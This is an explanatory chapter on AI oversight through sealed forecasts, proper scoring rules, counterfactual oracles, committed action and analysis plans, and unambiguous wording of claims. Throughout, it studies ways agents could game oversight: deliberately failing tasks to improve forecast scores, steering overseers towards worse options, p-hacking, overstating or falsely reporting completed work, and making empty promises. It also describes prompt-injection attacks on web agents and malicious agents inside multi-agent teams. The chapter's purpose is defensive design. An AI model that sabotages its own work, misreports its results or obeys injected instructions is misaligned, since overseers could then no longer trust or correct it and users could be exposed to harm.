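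If the early and final answers nearly always match, the overseer should treat the reasoning as an argument for the answer and check its claims. A match isn't a sign of dishonesty, since a model can recall a fact without deriving it. If the answers differ, the overseer can look for the step that changed the answer and focus on checking it.

The measurement stops working if the overseer rewards agreement between the early and final answers. A model in training would then gain by defending its first guess, and the private answer would in effect become binding. Penalising agreement is no better, because the model could learn to give a poor early answer and then visibly improve on it.

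Requiring a model to answer before it reasons does little harm on tasks such as choosing a tool, where the early answer rarely changes. The requirement is harmful for mathematics, navigation and other problems that the model has to work through. An overseer can tell which kind a task is by comparing early and final answers on past questions with known solutions.

An overseer can usually let a model reason first and still bind it to its answer, because the information the model could adapt to comes from outside its own reasoning, such as from an opponent's argument. For example, an overseer investigating a server crash can let the model read the logs and reason for as long as it needs, record the cause it names, and only then show it a second model's conclusion.

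## Collecting sealed predictions

An overseer can ask an agent for a prediction, such as a 90% chance that a server will restart cleanly, then record it and keep it sealed until the restart is over. This prevents the agent from revising the prediction and anyone else from reacting to it.

### What the overseer learns

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. A single forecast is weak evidence of calibration, because even a calibrated agent's 90% forecasts fail one time in ten. Twenty forecasts are much better evidence. If an agent gives each of 20 restarts a 90% chance of working and only 14 work, it is very probably overconfident, since a calibrated agent would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

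Forecasts also show whether an agent understands what its actions will do. If an agent predicts that a restart will log out about 300 users, and 310 are logged out, it can't plausibly claim that it didn't expect the logouts.

A recorded forecast is also a check on later explanations, which are easy to write once the outcome is known. Suppose the restart fails, and the agent says failure was likely because the disk was nearly full. If the sealed forecast gave the restart a 95% chance of success, the agent either hadn't noticed the lack of space or hadn't thought it mattered. All of this requires clear resolution criteria.

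### A score that rewards honesty

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. The table shows the score an agent can expect if it believes the restart has a 70% chance of working.

| Forecast | Penalty if the restart works | Penalty if it fails | Expected penalty |
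|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast does best, and this holds for any belief. If the agent believes that the probability is b and reports p, its expected penalty is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals b, so the agent gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Some natural alternatives are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, an agent that believed the probability was 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would exaggerate.

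Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers already use it, with the sign reversed, to train language models to predict text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. This may help explain why models are often well calibrated after that first stage of training, though later training can damage their calibration (*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, 2026).

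### Failing on purpose

The proof that honest forecasts minimize the expected penalty assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event, but an agent forecasting its own work can. If it has a 70% chance of success, it expects a penalty of 0.21 when it tries and forecasts honestly. It can reduce that penalty to zero by forecasting certain failure and then failing on purpose. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) described the same danger in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A company that runs an internal market on the success of a product release may give its staff a reason to sabotage it.

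The overseer can remove this incentive by also giving a reward w for success, measured on the same scale as the penalty. Let q be the agent's chance of success if it tries.

- If it tries and forecasts q, it expects q·w − q(1 − q).
- If it forecasts failure and fails on purpose, it gets 0.

Trying is better when q·w is greater than q(1 − q), that is, when w is greater than 1 − q. An agent with a 70% chance of success needs a reward above 0.3, and one with a 10% chance needs a reward above 0.9. The overseer usually doesn't know q, but a reward of at least 1 is enough for any agent with some chance of success, because 1 − q is then below 1. Such a reward also removes the incentive for partial sabotage, because an agent that lowers its chance to r and forecasts r expects r(w − 1 + r), which shrinks as r shrinks.

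This calculation leaves out the agent's effort. If trying lowers the agent's payoff by c, the reward must exceed 1 − q + c/q, which is 1.4 when q is 10% and c is 0.05. The reward must also depend on real success, because an agent that can fake success will confidently forecast it and receive the full payoff.

An overseer who only wants to measure calibration can avoid the problem by not rewarding forecasts. Another way is to ask for forecasts from a separate copy of the model that has no part in the work.

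### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster that takes no part in the work can still influence the outcome if people read its forecast. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

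p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is accurate only at 10%, 60% and 90%, where readers' reactions produce the probability that the newspaper printed. But none of these forecasts gives the AI its best Brier score.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
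| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is wrong by more than five percentage points and makes a run almost inevitable, but it scores best because near-certain events are easier to predict.

Switching to a different proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some situations, and that under mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. For yes/no questions, they construct rules that make the error as small as the overseer likes. But these rules penalize a small misstatement vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might learn to be accurate only where the penalties are large. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations of 948 random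 worlds with five possible outcomes, the forecast with the best Brier score missed the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.100, roughly the result of putting one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low.

Sealing the forecast removes this route of influence. Depositors can't react to a number they haven't seen, so the chance of a run no longer depends on p, and the Brier score rewards honesty again. Most work on scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event, and sealing restores that assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of it to McCarthy in 1956.

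The forecast must be hidden from everyone else who could affect the result, including the grader, since a reviewer who has read "95% likely to work" may look less hard for faults. Publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the forecast, can prove later that nobody altered it. But sealing the forecast doesn't stop an agent from sabotaging its own work, so the reward for success is still necessary. Sealing also prevents people from using the forecast as a warning.

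### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to read most of an AI's forecasts without giving it a reason to manipulate its readers. The proposed "counterfactual oracle" is an AI that only answers questions. After each answer, a random draw decides whether people read it.

- With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automated process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
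- Otherwise, the oracle receives no reward and its episode ends. People then read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by writing answers that influence people. It doesn't know the result of the draw when it answers, so it should always give its best forecast for a world where its answer stays hidden. In the bank example, it would estimate the chance of a run if the newspaper printed no forecast. The design assumes the oracle can't manipulate the automated process that scores it.

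The overseer can't use the hidden answers, which are the only ones the oracle learns from. If the system hides 1% of answers, collecting 1,000 scored ones takes about 100,000 questions. If it hides half, about 2,000 questions are enough, but the people who asked can't use 1,000 of the answers. The overseer can't replace a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Some questions also need a test to settle them. An oracle has a reason to answer "Will this treatment work?" well only if doctors test the treatment even when its answer is hidden.

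The answers that people do read may also be wrong, because people's reactions can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if the prediction stayed hidden. If the prediction was public, investors and customers responded to it, and the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict the fixed profits almost perfectly. But if it correctly predicted a fixed profit of 10 and people read the prediction, the company earned 13.

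*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that forecasts of risks ought to be self-negating prophecies, meaning that they lead people to prevent what they predict. For example, the warning "The disk will fill up by Friday if nobody reads this" is useful because someone can read it and clear some space.

### Actions that nobody takes

Overseers often want a forecast for each option before they choose one. But as Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored, because nobody finds out what would have happened under the others.

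Suppose an agent believes that repair A has a 60% chance of fixing a server and repair B has a 10% chance. The overseer will try whichever repair gets the higher forecast. If the agent is honest, the overseer tries A, and the agent expects a penalty of 0.24. If the agent claims that A has only a 5% chance but forecasts B honestly, the overseer tries B, and the agent expects a penalty of 0.09. Its false forecast for A is never scored because the overseer doesn't try A. The agent therefore expects a lower penalty when it steers the overseer to the repair that is more likely to fail, because that repair's outcome is easier to predict.

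Chen and colleagues' solution is to randomise the decision so that every action has some chance. The overseer might try the repair with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, and divide each penalty by the probability of the action taken. An honest agent's expected penalty is then

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33.

The probabilities cancel, so the agent can't lower its penalty by influencing the choice. Claiming 5% for repair A now adds (0.05 − 0.60)², or about 0.30, to its expected penalty.

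Randomising means the overseer must sometimes take an action that it expects to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) emphasises. In this example, the chance of fixing the server falls from 60% to 55%. Trying the weaker repair only 1% of the time would reduce this loss, but the overseer would then have to multiply the forecasting penalty for that repair by 100, and the agent's score would depend heavily on luck. Randomising is also unacceptable when one of the options could do serious damage. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that if several forecasters compete, the overseer can randomise over only some of the actions and still reward honest forecasts about those actions.

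An overseer who doesn't need a forecast for every option can ask the agent to recommend one option and give a forecast for that option alone. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies which scoring rules make an expert honest about both. The reward that prevents sabotage works here too. With w = 1, the agent's average reward is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 for recommending repair A and 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01 for recommending B. The agent therefore recommends A, but it has no particular reason to tell the truth about B.

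### How well models predict their own success

Even without an incentive to mislead, models have been poor at estimating their own chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another estimated the chance of success. When making an estimate before the work began, the second copy could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything.

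| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast before the work | Brier score | Brier score from always forecasting the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The last column is a demanding comparison because the models didn't know their success rates. But an overseer with records of earlier tasks would roughly know those rates, and could have made better forecasts than any of these models without reading the tasks.

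An overseer can correct overconfidence if it is consistent. Kaddour and colleagues used the actual outcomes to rescale forecasts that GPT-5.2-Codex had made after the work, which reduced the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't help a model tell which tasks it will fail. For forecasts made before the work, the AUC for telling solved tasks from failed ones, where 0.5 is guessing, was only 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini.

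Forecasts made after the work were no better, even though the forecaster could read the finished code. The AUC was lower for all three models (0.58, 0.55 and 0.51), but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance that a change to a web browser would succeed, because the right name for a setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading plausible code written by another copy of the model, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. An overseer who asks for a forecast only after the work would miss the earlier, more cautious estimate.

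Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident, on 1,140 short programming tasks and on longer, multi-step tasks. On the longer tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their forecasts. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. All the models made roughly rational choices given the probabilities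 they stated. This suggests that the stated probabilities reflect estimates the models act on, even though the estimates are too high.

Developers have since released stronger models, so an overseer should repeat these measurements with the model in use. Training may also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding small models in text-based games for confidence that matched the outcome. Their confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and their success rate didn't fall, so there was no sign of deliberate failure. The models learned to predict which tasks they would probably fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail.

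### How well models predict experiments

More recent studies have asked frontier models to predict experimental results, and the models do better at this, though not well enough to replace the experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Five models then predicted each new score from the code, its current score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. However, its predictions accounted for only about half the variance in the actual changes (R² = 0.49), and it underestimated large effects by about 40%. Models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about others', but the experiment did not reward them for favoring their own.

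*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much models' predictions could still improve. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 AI experiments from descriptions of them and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. Repeating some experiments with different random seeds showed how much error no forecaster could avoid. The models had closed about half the gap between the error from assuming the last score would repeat and this unavoidable error. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, without being asked. It used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the uncertainty was large (0.86 to 2.18), and it also read more of the literature, so the gain can't be credited to the predictions.

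Laboratory experiments are harder to predict. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept results in chemistry, biology, medicine and materials science hidden until an agent had submitted a ranking of the candidates. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average on 100 tasks from published studies, at 0.478, but it had scores on only 44 of them because of safety refusals. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. At its highest effort setting, it typically took 4.8 times as long and did no better. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, which no agent could have looked up, almost every model still beat chance.

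The average combines very different scores on questions about the same materials. Every model ranked a set of battery electrolytes almost perfectly by how well they conduct ions, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. The models scored only between −0.55 and 0.07 on the range of voltages that the electrolytes can withstand. A good record on one kind of prediction is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on another, even within a single project.

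Agreement among several models isn't a safe substitute for a track record. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the models' rankings correlated more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), because the models relied on similar rules of thumb. If three models independently seal the same forecast, they may be making the same mistake.

A model's confidence may not identify its good forecasts either. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models and human experts 405 questions about recent experiments. Both were right about a fifth of the time. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. These models are older than the ones Bansal and Tu tested, but an overseer can run the same check on any model by collecting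 perhaps a hundred sealed forecasts of one kind and comparing how often the high-confidence and low-confidence ones came true. If the rates are about the same, the model's confidence shouldn't influence which actions receive human review.

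## Requiring a plan before the work starts

Unlike a forecast, a plan commits an agent to what it will do. Overseers need action plans mainly because something may lead an agent astray in the middle of a task. They also need analysis plans, which fix how conclusions will be drawn from data, because a researcher who can wait to choose a method can pick the one that gives the desired result.

### Writing and approving an action plan

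Suppose a server's disk is nearly full, and an overseer asks an agent to free some space. Before it changes anything, the agent writes down:

1. its steps (find log files older than 30 days, copy them to backup storage, check the copies, delete the originals);
2. the permissions it needs (read and delete files in the log folder, write to backup storage);
3. the conditions under which it will stop and ask (more than 500 files match, or a copy fails its check).

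The overseer corrects the plan if necessary and approves it. Software then compares each of the agent's actions with the plan. If the agent tries to do something that isn't in the plan, such as deleting a database file, the software blocks the action or alerts the overseer.

Permissions are the easiest part of a plan to enforce. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents in which every tool request goes through a gateway. The gateway forwards a request only if the current step of the plan grants that tool to that agent. But it doesn't inspect what the agent asks the tool to do, so an agent that may delete log files could still delete the wrong ones. The overseer therefore has to keep permissions narrow or also check the results.

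### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

Agents that use websites usually read a page, take one action, and read the next page before choosing another. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an attacker might post a forum comment with instructions to open the settings page and send the user's private data to some address. A step-by-step agent reads that comment while it is deciding what to do next.

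If the agent must commit to its plan before it reads any such text, the comment cannot add a step. Text from the page can still supply a value the plan needs, such as a price, or determine which branch of the plan runs, but the agent wrote every branch beforehand.

*SPA* (2026) calls designs of this kind "plan-first defenses". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, one of the best known. One model writes the plan as a computer program without seeing outside data, and a second model reads the untrusted text but can't change the program. Another design, ACE, hides even the names and descriptions of installed tools from the planner, because an attacker could have written those too.

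In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to websites. Their agent, Baya, receives the user's request and a list of operations the site supports. It writes a program and tests it on simulated responses before a separate process runs it on the live site. The researchers compared Baya with two step-by-step agents, one of which could use the same operations.

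| | Baya | Step by step, browser and site operations | Step by step, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attacks that influenced the agent's behaviour | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Completed attacks, worst combination of model and site | 0% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Average cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |
| Average time per task | 327 s | 87 s | 60 s |

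The second row counts attacks that got an agent to do something towards the attacker's goal, even if the agent never reached that goal. Completed attacks were rare for every agent. Among the step-by-step agents, attacks succeeded in only one of the twelve combinations of agent, model and site, where 2 of 36 did. The measured reduction in actual damage is therefore small. The stronger argument for Baya is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising a malicious instruction, so it should hold against better attacks too.

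Early commitment probably doesn't explain why Baya also completed more tasks. An earlier version also fixed its plans in advance, but wrote them in a rigid format instead of as programs. On average, with three models and four sites weighted equally, that version completed about 60% of tasks, compared with 65% for the step-by-step agent with the same operations and 79% for the version that writes programs. Fixing the plan seems to have lowered the completion rate somewhat, and writing it as code seems to have raised the rate by more.

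The design has other limits. The researchers had to build the list of operations for each site by hand. An attacker can still influence the outcome within the plan, for instance by tricking the agent into buying a counterfeit product, and Chow and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. Baya also can't handle a request such as "do whatever my boss's latest email says", because the steps come from untrusted text. An earlier analysis found no tasks of this kind in the benchmark, so the completion rates don't reflect what users would lose by being unable to make such requests.

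### How much of the plan to fix

An agent that doesn't know its surroundings has to guess to write a full plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) measured how much those guesses hurt performance in two simulated environments. In one, the agent had to find a route through nine rooms to a coin without knowing which rooms were connected. In the other, it had to move a household object from one place to another across five rooms.

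Some agents planned all the way to the goal, made assumptions about whatever they didn't know, and made a new plan when the simulator rejected an action. Others planned only as far as they had observed. In the coin game, some of the agents that planned to the goal also received statistics about the layout, for example that one room lies directly east of another in 86% of the problems. The table shows averages for agents that wrote their plans directly as actions.

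| Environment | How the agent planned | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | As far as it had observed | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Coin | Full plan | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Coin | Full plan, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Coin | Full plan with statistics, cautious after failures | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Household | As far as it had observed | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Household | Full plan | 2.8 | 3.7 |

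All of these agents solved at least 98% of the problems, so the choice was between failed actions and extra calls. In the coin game without statistics, a full plan saved about half a call and caused nearly three failed actions. With the statistics, it saved almost two calls. In the household game, full plans also saved about two calls, presumably because the models had already learned where people tend to keep things.

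The cautious agents never received the statistics, so part of the saving may come from better information instead of longer plans. The statistics were also perfectly accurate because the researchers had calculated them from the test problems themselves. In a variant where the model described the environment for a separate planning program, it treated likely connections almost as facts. Wrong statistics would probably have led to more failures, though the researchers didn't test this. A failed action in these games also did less harm than deleting the wrong file would, because the simulator rejected it and left everything unchanged, so the agent only wasted an attempt. Huang and colleagues recommend full plans when the agent has reliable background knowledge and mistakes are easy to undo, and shorter ones when mistakes are serious.

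With a long plan, an error can also go unnoticed for a while. In about a fifth of planning rounds in the coin game, a full planner entered a different room from the one its plan named and carried on. Of these 809 rounds, 805 later ended in a rejected action. A plan should therefore state the expected result of each step, so that software can stop the agent at the first mismatch.

If an agent plans only a few steps ahead and reads untrusted text between plans, prompt injection becomes a danger again. To avoid this, the overseer can first let the agent explore with read-only access to trusted sources, such as the server's own list of files, and then require a full plan. If the agent can't avoid untrusted text, the overseer can fix the goal, permissions and stopping conditions for the whole task and leave only the detailed steps open.

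### Steps the agent can't carry out

An overseer may approve a sensible plan that the agent has no means of completing. Tang and colleagues measured how often models make empty promises, in the sense defined earlier. They gave models 293 requests to do something later, such as remind the user to pay the rent tomorrow. The main test used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They were fairly small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

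When these models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, 45.9% of their responses failed. In 37.2% of responses the model made an empty promise, and in 8.7% it claimed to have already done something it hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of its responses. Its failure rate was lower mostly because it declined or told users how to get the result themselves.

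The two rates aren't strictly comparable because GPT-6.1 Sol ran with different settings and judged all the responses, including its own. The judge misclassified some honest replies as empty promises, but the open-weight rate is still at least 31.5% with all such errors removed. Over half the requests came from handwritten templates, which produced more failures (51.7%) than requests adapted from real voice commands (26.2%). Promises in a chat may differ from steps in a work plan, so an overseer shouldn't expect either rate to apply exactly to work plans.

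Telling the open-weight models what they could and couldn't do once a conversation ended cut their failure rate to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A firmer instruction, to call the right tool or say no, worked better but made the models decline more requests they could have fulfilled. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite any faulty ones removed slightly more failures than the firmer instruction and caused fewer needless refusals.

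The equivalent check for a plan comes before approval. The agent names the tool it will use for each step, and software confirms that the tool exists and that the agent can access it. If a step has to happen later, the software should also confirm that the agent has scheduled it. Even with a scheduler available, the open-weight models failed to use it for 7.6% of the promises that depended on it.

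### Searching for a flattering result

An analysis plan addresses p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting only those that show a significant effect. Suppose an AI agent tests a training method that has no effect, and each analysis has a 5% chance of showing a significant effect by accident. If the agent tries 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The agent could then report one significant result and leave out the other 19 analyses, and every sentence in its report would be true.

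Researchers experimenting on language models can easily try many designs and report only the one that gives the result they want, because changing the model, the prompt or the rule for discarding odd answers costs almost nothing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the person or model has just seen. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether models show this bias. Depending on the version, the models appeared to have a strong bias, no bias or a strong bias in the opposite direction.

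Some evidence suggests that AI agents select or overstate results on their own. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites two studies, by Luo and colleagues (2025) and Asher and colleagues (2026), as showing that automated research systems often p-hack without human direction. Tang and colleagues cite other studies in which agents overstated the work they had completed or wrote reports that didn't match their logs. False and unsupported claims were also common in the coding agents' work reports described at the start. An overseer can't detect selection from a final report alone, because the report omits the discarded analyses.

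### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

Registering a plan prevents this search only if the researcher can't run the analysis first. That is hard to guarantee when the analysis relies on a language model that anyone can query at any time. Thomas and colleagues propose a way around the problem:

1. Develop the procedure on current models.
2. Register the full procedure, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
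3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered procedure on it and report the result.

They tested this on two tasks in which any reported effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The researchers assumed that none were, since the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

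The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same combination worked on the next model released.

| Test | Successful manipulations | Blocked on the next model | Still successful |
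|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 6 |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 12 |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) | 1 |

The totals above include the seven cases in the last row. The researchers registered their own procedure for these cases before the deciding model, Grok 4.20, came out.

The method missed about a quarter of the manipulations. In the review task, four of the six that it missed used prompts that gave the model ten reviews at once, a format that misled several successive models. The method can't remove a bias that successive models share. A researcher who picked the most promising combination could also succeed slightly more often in some settings, but the method still blocked at least 60% of such attempts.

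The bar for success in the diary task was low, at 53%. With 100 pairs, a standard significance test requires 59%, and only 2 of the 184 usable results reached that. About 24% of all results passed the 53% bar. Combinations that had succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, which is hardly better than the overall rate. Many of the original successes were therefore probably chance variation. The experiment shows that commitment removes the benefit of searching through such variation, but it is weaker evidence about a prompt that strongly biases every model.

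Waiting for a new model without registering a plan doesn't help, because the researcher can search again. Four of the six models that came out after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one of the 11 combinations. Registering a plan and then waiting for a new model delays the analysis, by a median of about ten days in the period studied. In the diary task, this method detected real effects about as reliably as repeating the analysis on the same model.

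An overseer can apply the same principle to other kinds of research by withholding the data that will decide the result. The agent develops its analysis on one part of the data and registers the plan. The overseer then runs the planned analysis once on another part, which the agent has never been able to access.

### What an analysis plan has to record

Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments with AI agents. It calls for:

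- the exact version of each model, its settings, and the limits on length and retries;
- the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can change the results;
- the main outcome, the statistical test, and the threshold for a positive result;
- the rules for excluding malformed answers and refusals;
- every variant the researcher will run, with a promise to report all of them;
- which analyses test a hypothesis and which only explore the data;
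- the pilot history, meaning which prompts and models the researcher tried before registering.

The plan may include decisions that depend on early results, as long as it also includes the rule for making each one. In one of Vaccaro's examples, a researcher will use harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right in a pilot.

Horton and colleagues have questioned whether registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that such experiments need registration because they make it easy to search for a version that works. A harder objection is that a researcher can search first and then register only the version that worked. The pilot history is meant to expose this, but Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about it. An overseer of an AI agent can do better by routing all of the agent's experiments through a system that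 logs them, so that the overseer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it tried.

The log also helps against an agent that registers many plans and reports only the one that succeeds, because the overseer can require a result for every registered plan.

### Rules for changing a plan

Some plans will turn out to be wrong, so the overseer should decide in advance how an agent may change them. The right rule depends on the proposed change and on the information the agent has gathered so far.

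| Rule | When it suits |
|---|---|
| The agent may change the plan freely | Reversible details within existing permissions, such as the order in which it copies files; analyses labelled as exploratory |
| The agent logs the change and its reason, and the old version stays on record | A new method for the same goal, such as replacing a broken tool; a change to an analysis before any results are in |
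| The overseer has to approve the change | New permissions, irreversible actions, a new definition of success, or a step suggested by untrusted text |
| The agent may make the change but loses credit for the original commitment | A change to the main analysis after the agent has seen the results |

Under the last rule, the agent can still report what it found, but only as an exploratory result that needs to be tested on fresh data. Similarly, in the protocol described earlier, revising a claim starts a new review.

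An attacker can use the reasons for a change to rewrite the plan, so those reasons need as much care as the change itself. Mallick and colleagues built Kaer to deal with this. When an agent fails at a step, it picks a reason from a fixed list, such as "endpoint access denied", instead of explaining the problem to the planner in its own words. The planner can then change only unfinished steps, using seven kinds of repair. The user must approve any permissions outside the original policy, and each task has a limited number of repairs.

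The tests of Kaer used 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that appeared only during the work. In the attack trials, one agent in the team was malicious. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How the plan could change | Tasks completed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Freely, based on agents' messages (Magentic-One) | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| Only within rules fixed at the start (ControlValve) | 54.3% | 69.8% |
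| Kaer's repairs, with failures explained in free text | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Kaer's repairs, with failures chosen from the list | 64.3% | 92.3% |

The last two rows differ only in how agents report failures. Replacing free text with the list cut successful attacks from 199 to 63 out of 820, but also lowered task completion by ten percentage points. Most of the lost tasks needed a detail that agents couldn't report with the list, such as where the missing data was. In such cases, a person could read the agent's explanation and approve the change. The tasks were designed to need a change of plan, so the completion rates are lower than they would be under strict rules in routine work.

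Kaer changes a plan only after a reported failure, so the plan stays the same when an agent wrongly reports success. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose agents often did this even without an attacker, Kaer completed only 41.4% of tasks, the fewest of any system in the comparison. It also blocked only slightly more attacks than ControlValve (79.9% against 78.7%). In a test with GPT-5.6 Sol in which the malicious agent always reported success, having a language model check the output of each finished step raised the share of blocked attacks from 86.6% to 96.8%.

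The overseer can also use the log of amendments to decide when to require a plan. If an agent changes most of its plans soon after starting, the overseer is probably asking for them before the agent knows enough, and should allow more time for exploration.

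## Wording a commitment so that it cannot be reinterpreted

Vague wording is the easiest way to game a commitment requirement, because the agent can reinterpret the commitment without amending it. Locking the text doesn't prevent this, so the overseer has to settle what the words mean before anyone knows which meaning will be convenient.

### Claims with two readings

In 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people to find out how a dishonest debater could win. They published an account in 2020. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating lump of ice with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics than they did. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time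 after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The dishonest debater often dodged questions, for instance by pretending not to understand them. The researchers considered stricter formats, including making debaters commit to claims in advance, but a debater held to a particular sentence still interpreted it in whatever way suited the latest challenge.

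The simplest example is about prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater says there are five. It supports this by claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two primes between 5 and 10. The first claim is true. The second is true only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

| Reading | Primes between 5 and 10 | Is the second claim true? | Would the two claims give five primes? |
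|---|---|---|---|
| 5 counts | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because they count 5 twice |
| 5 doesn't count | 7 | No | Yes |

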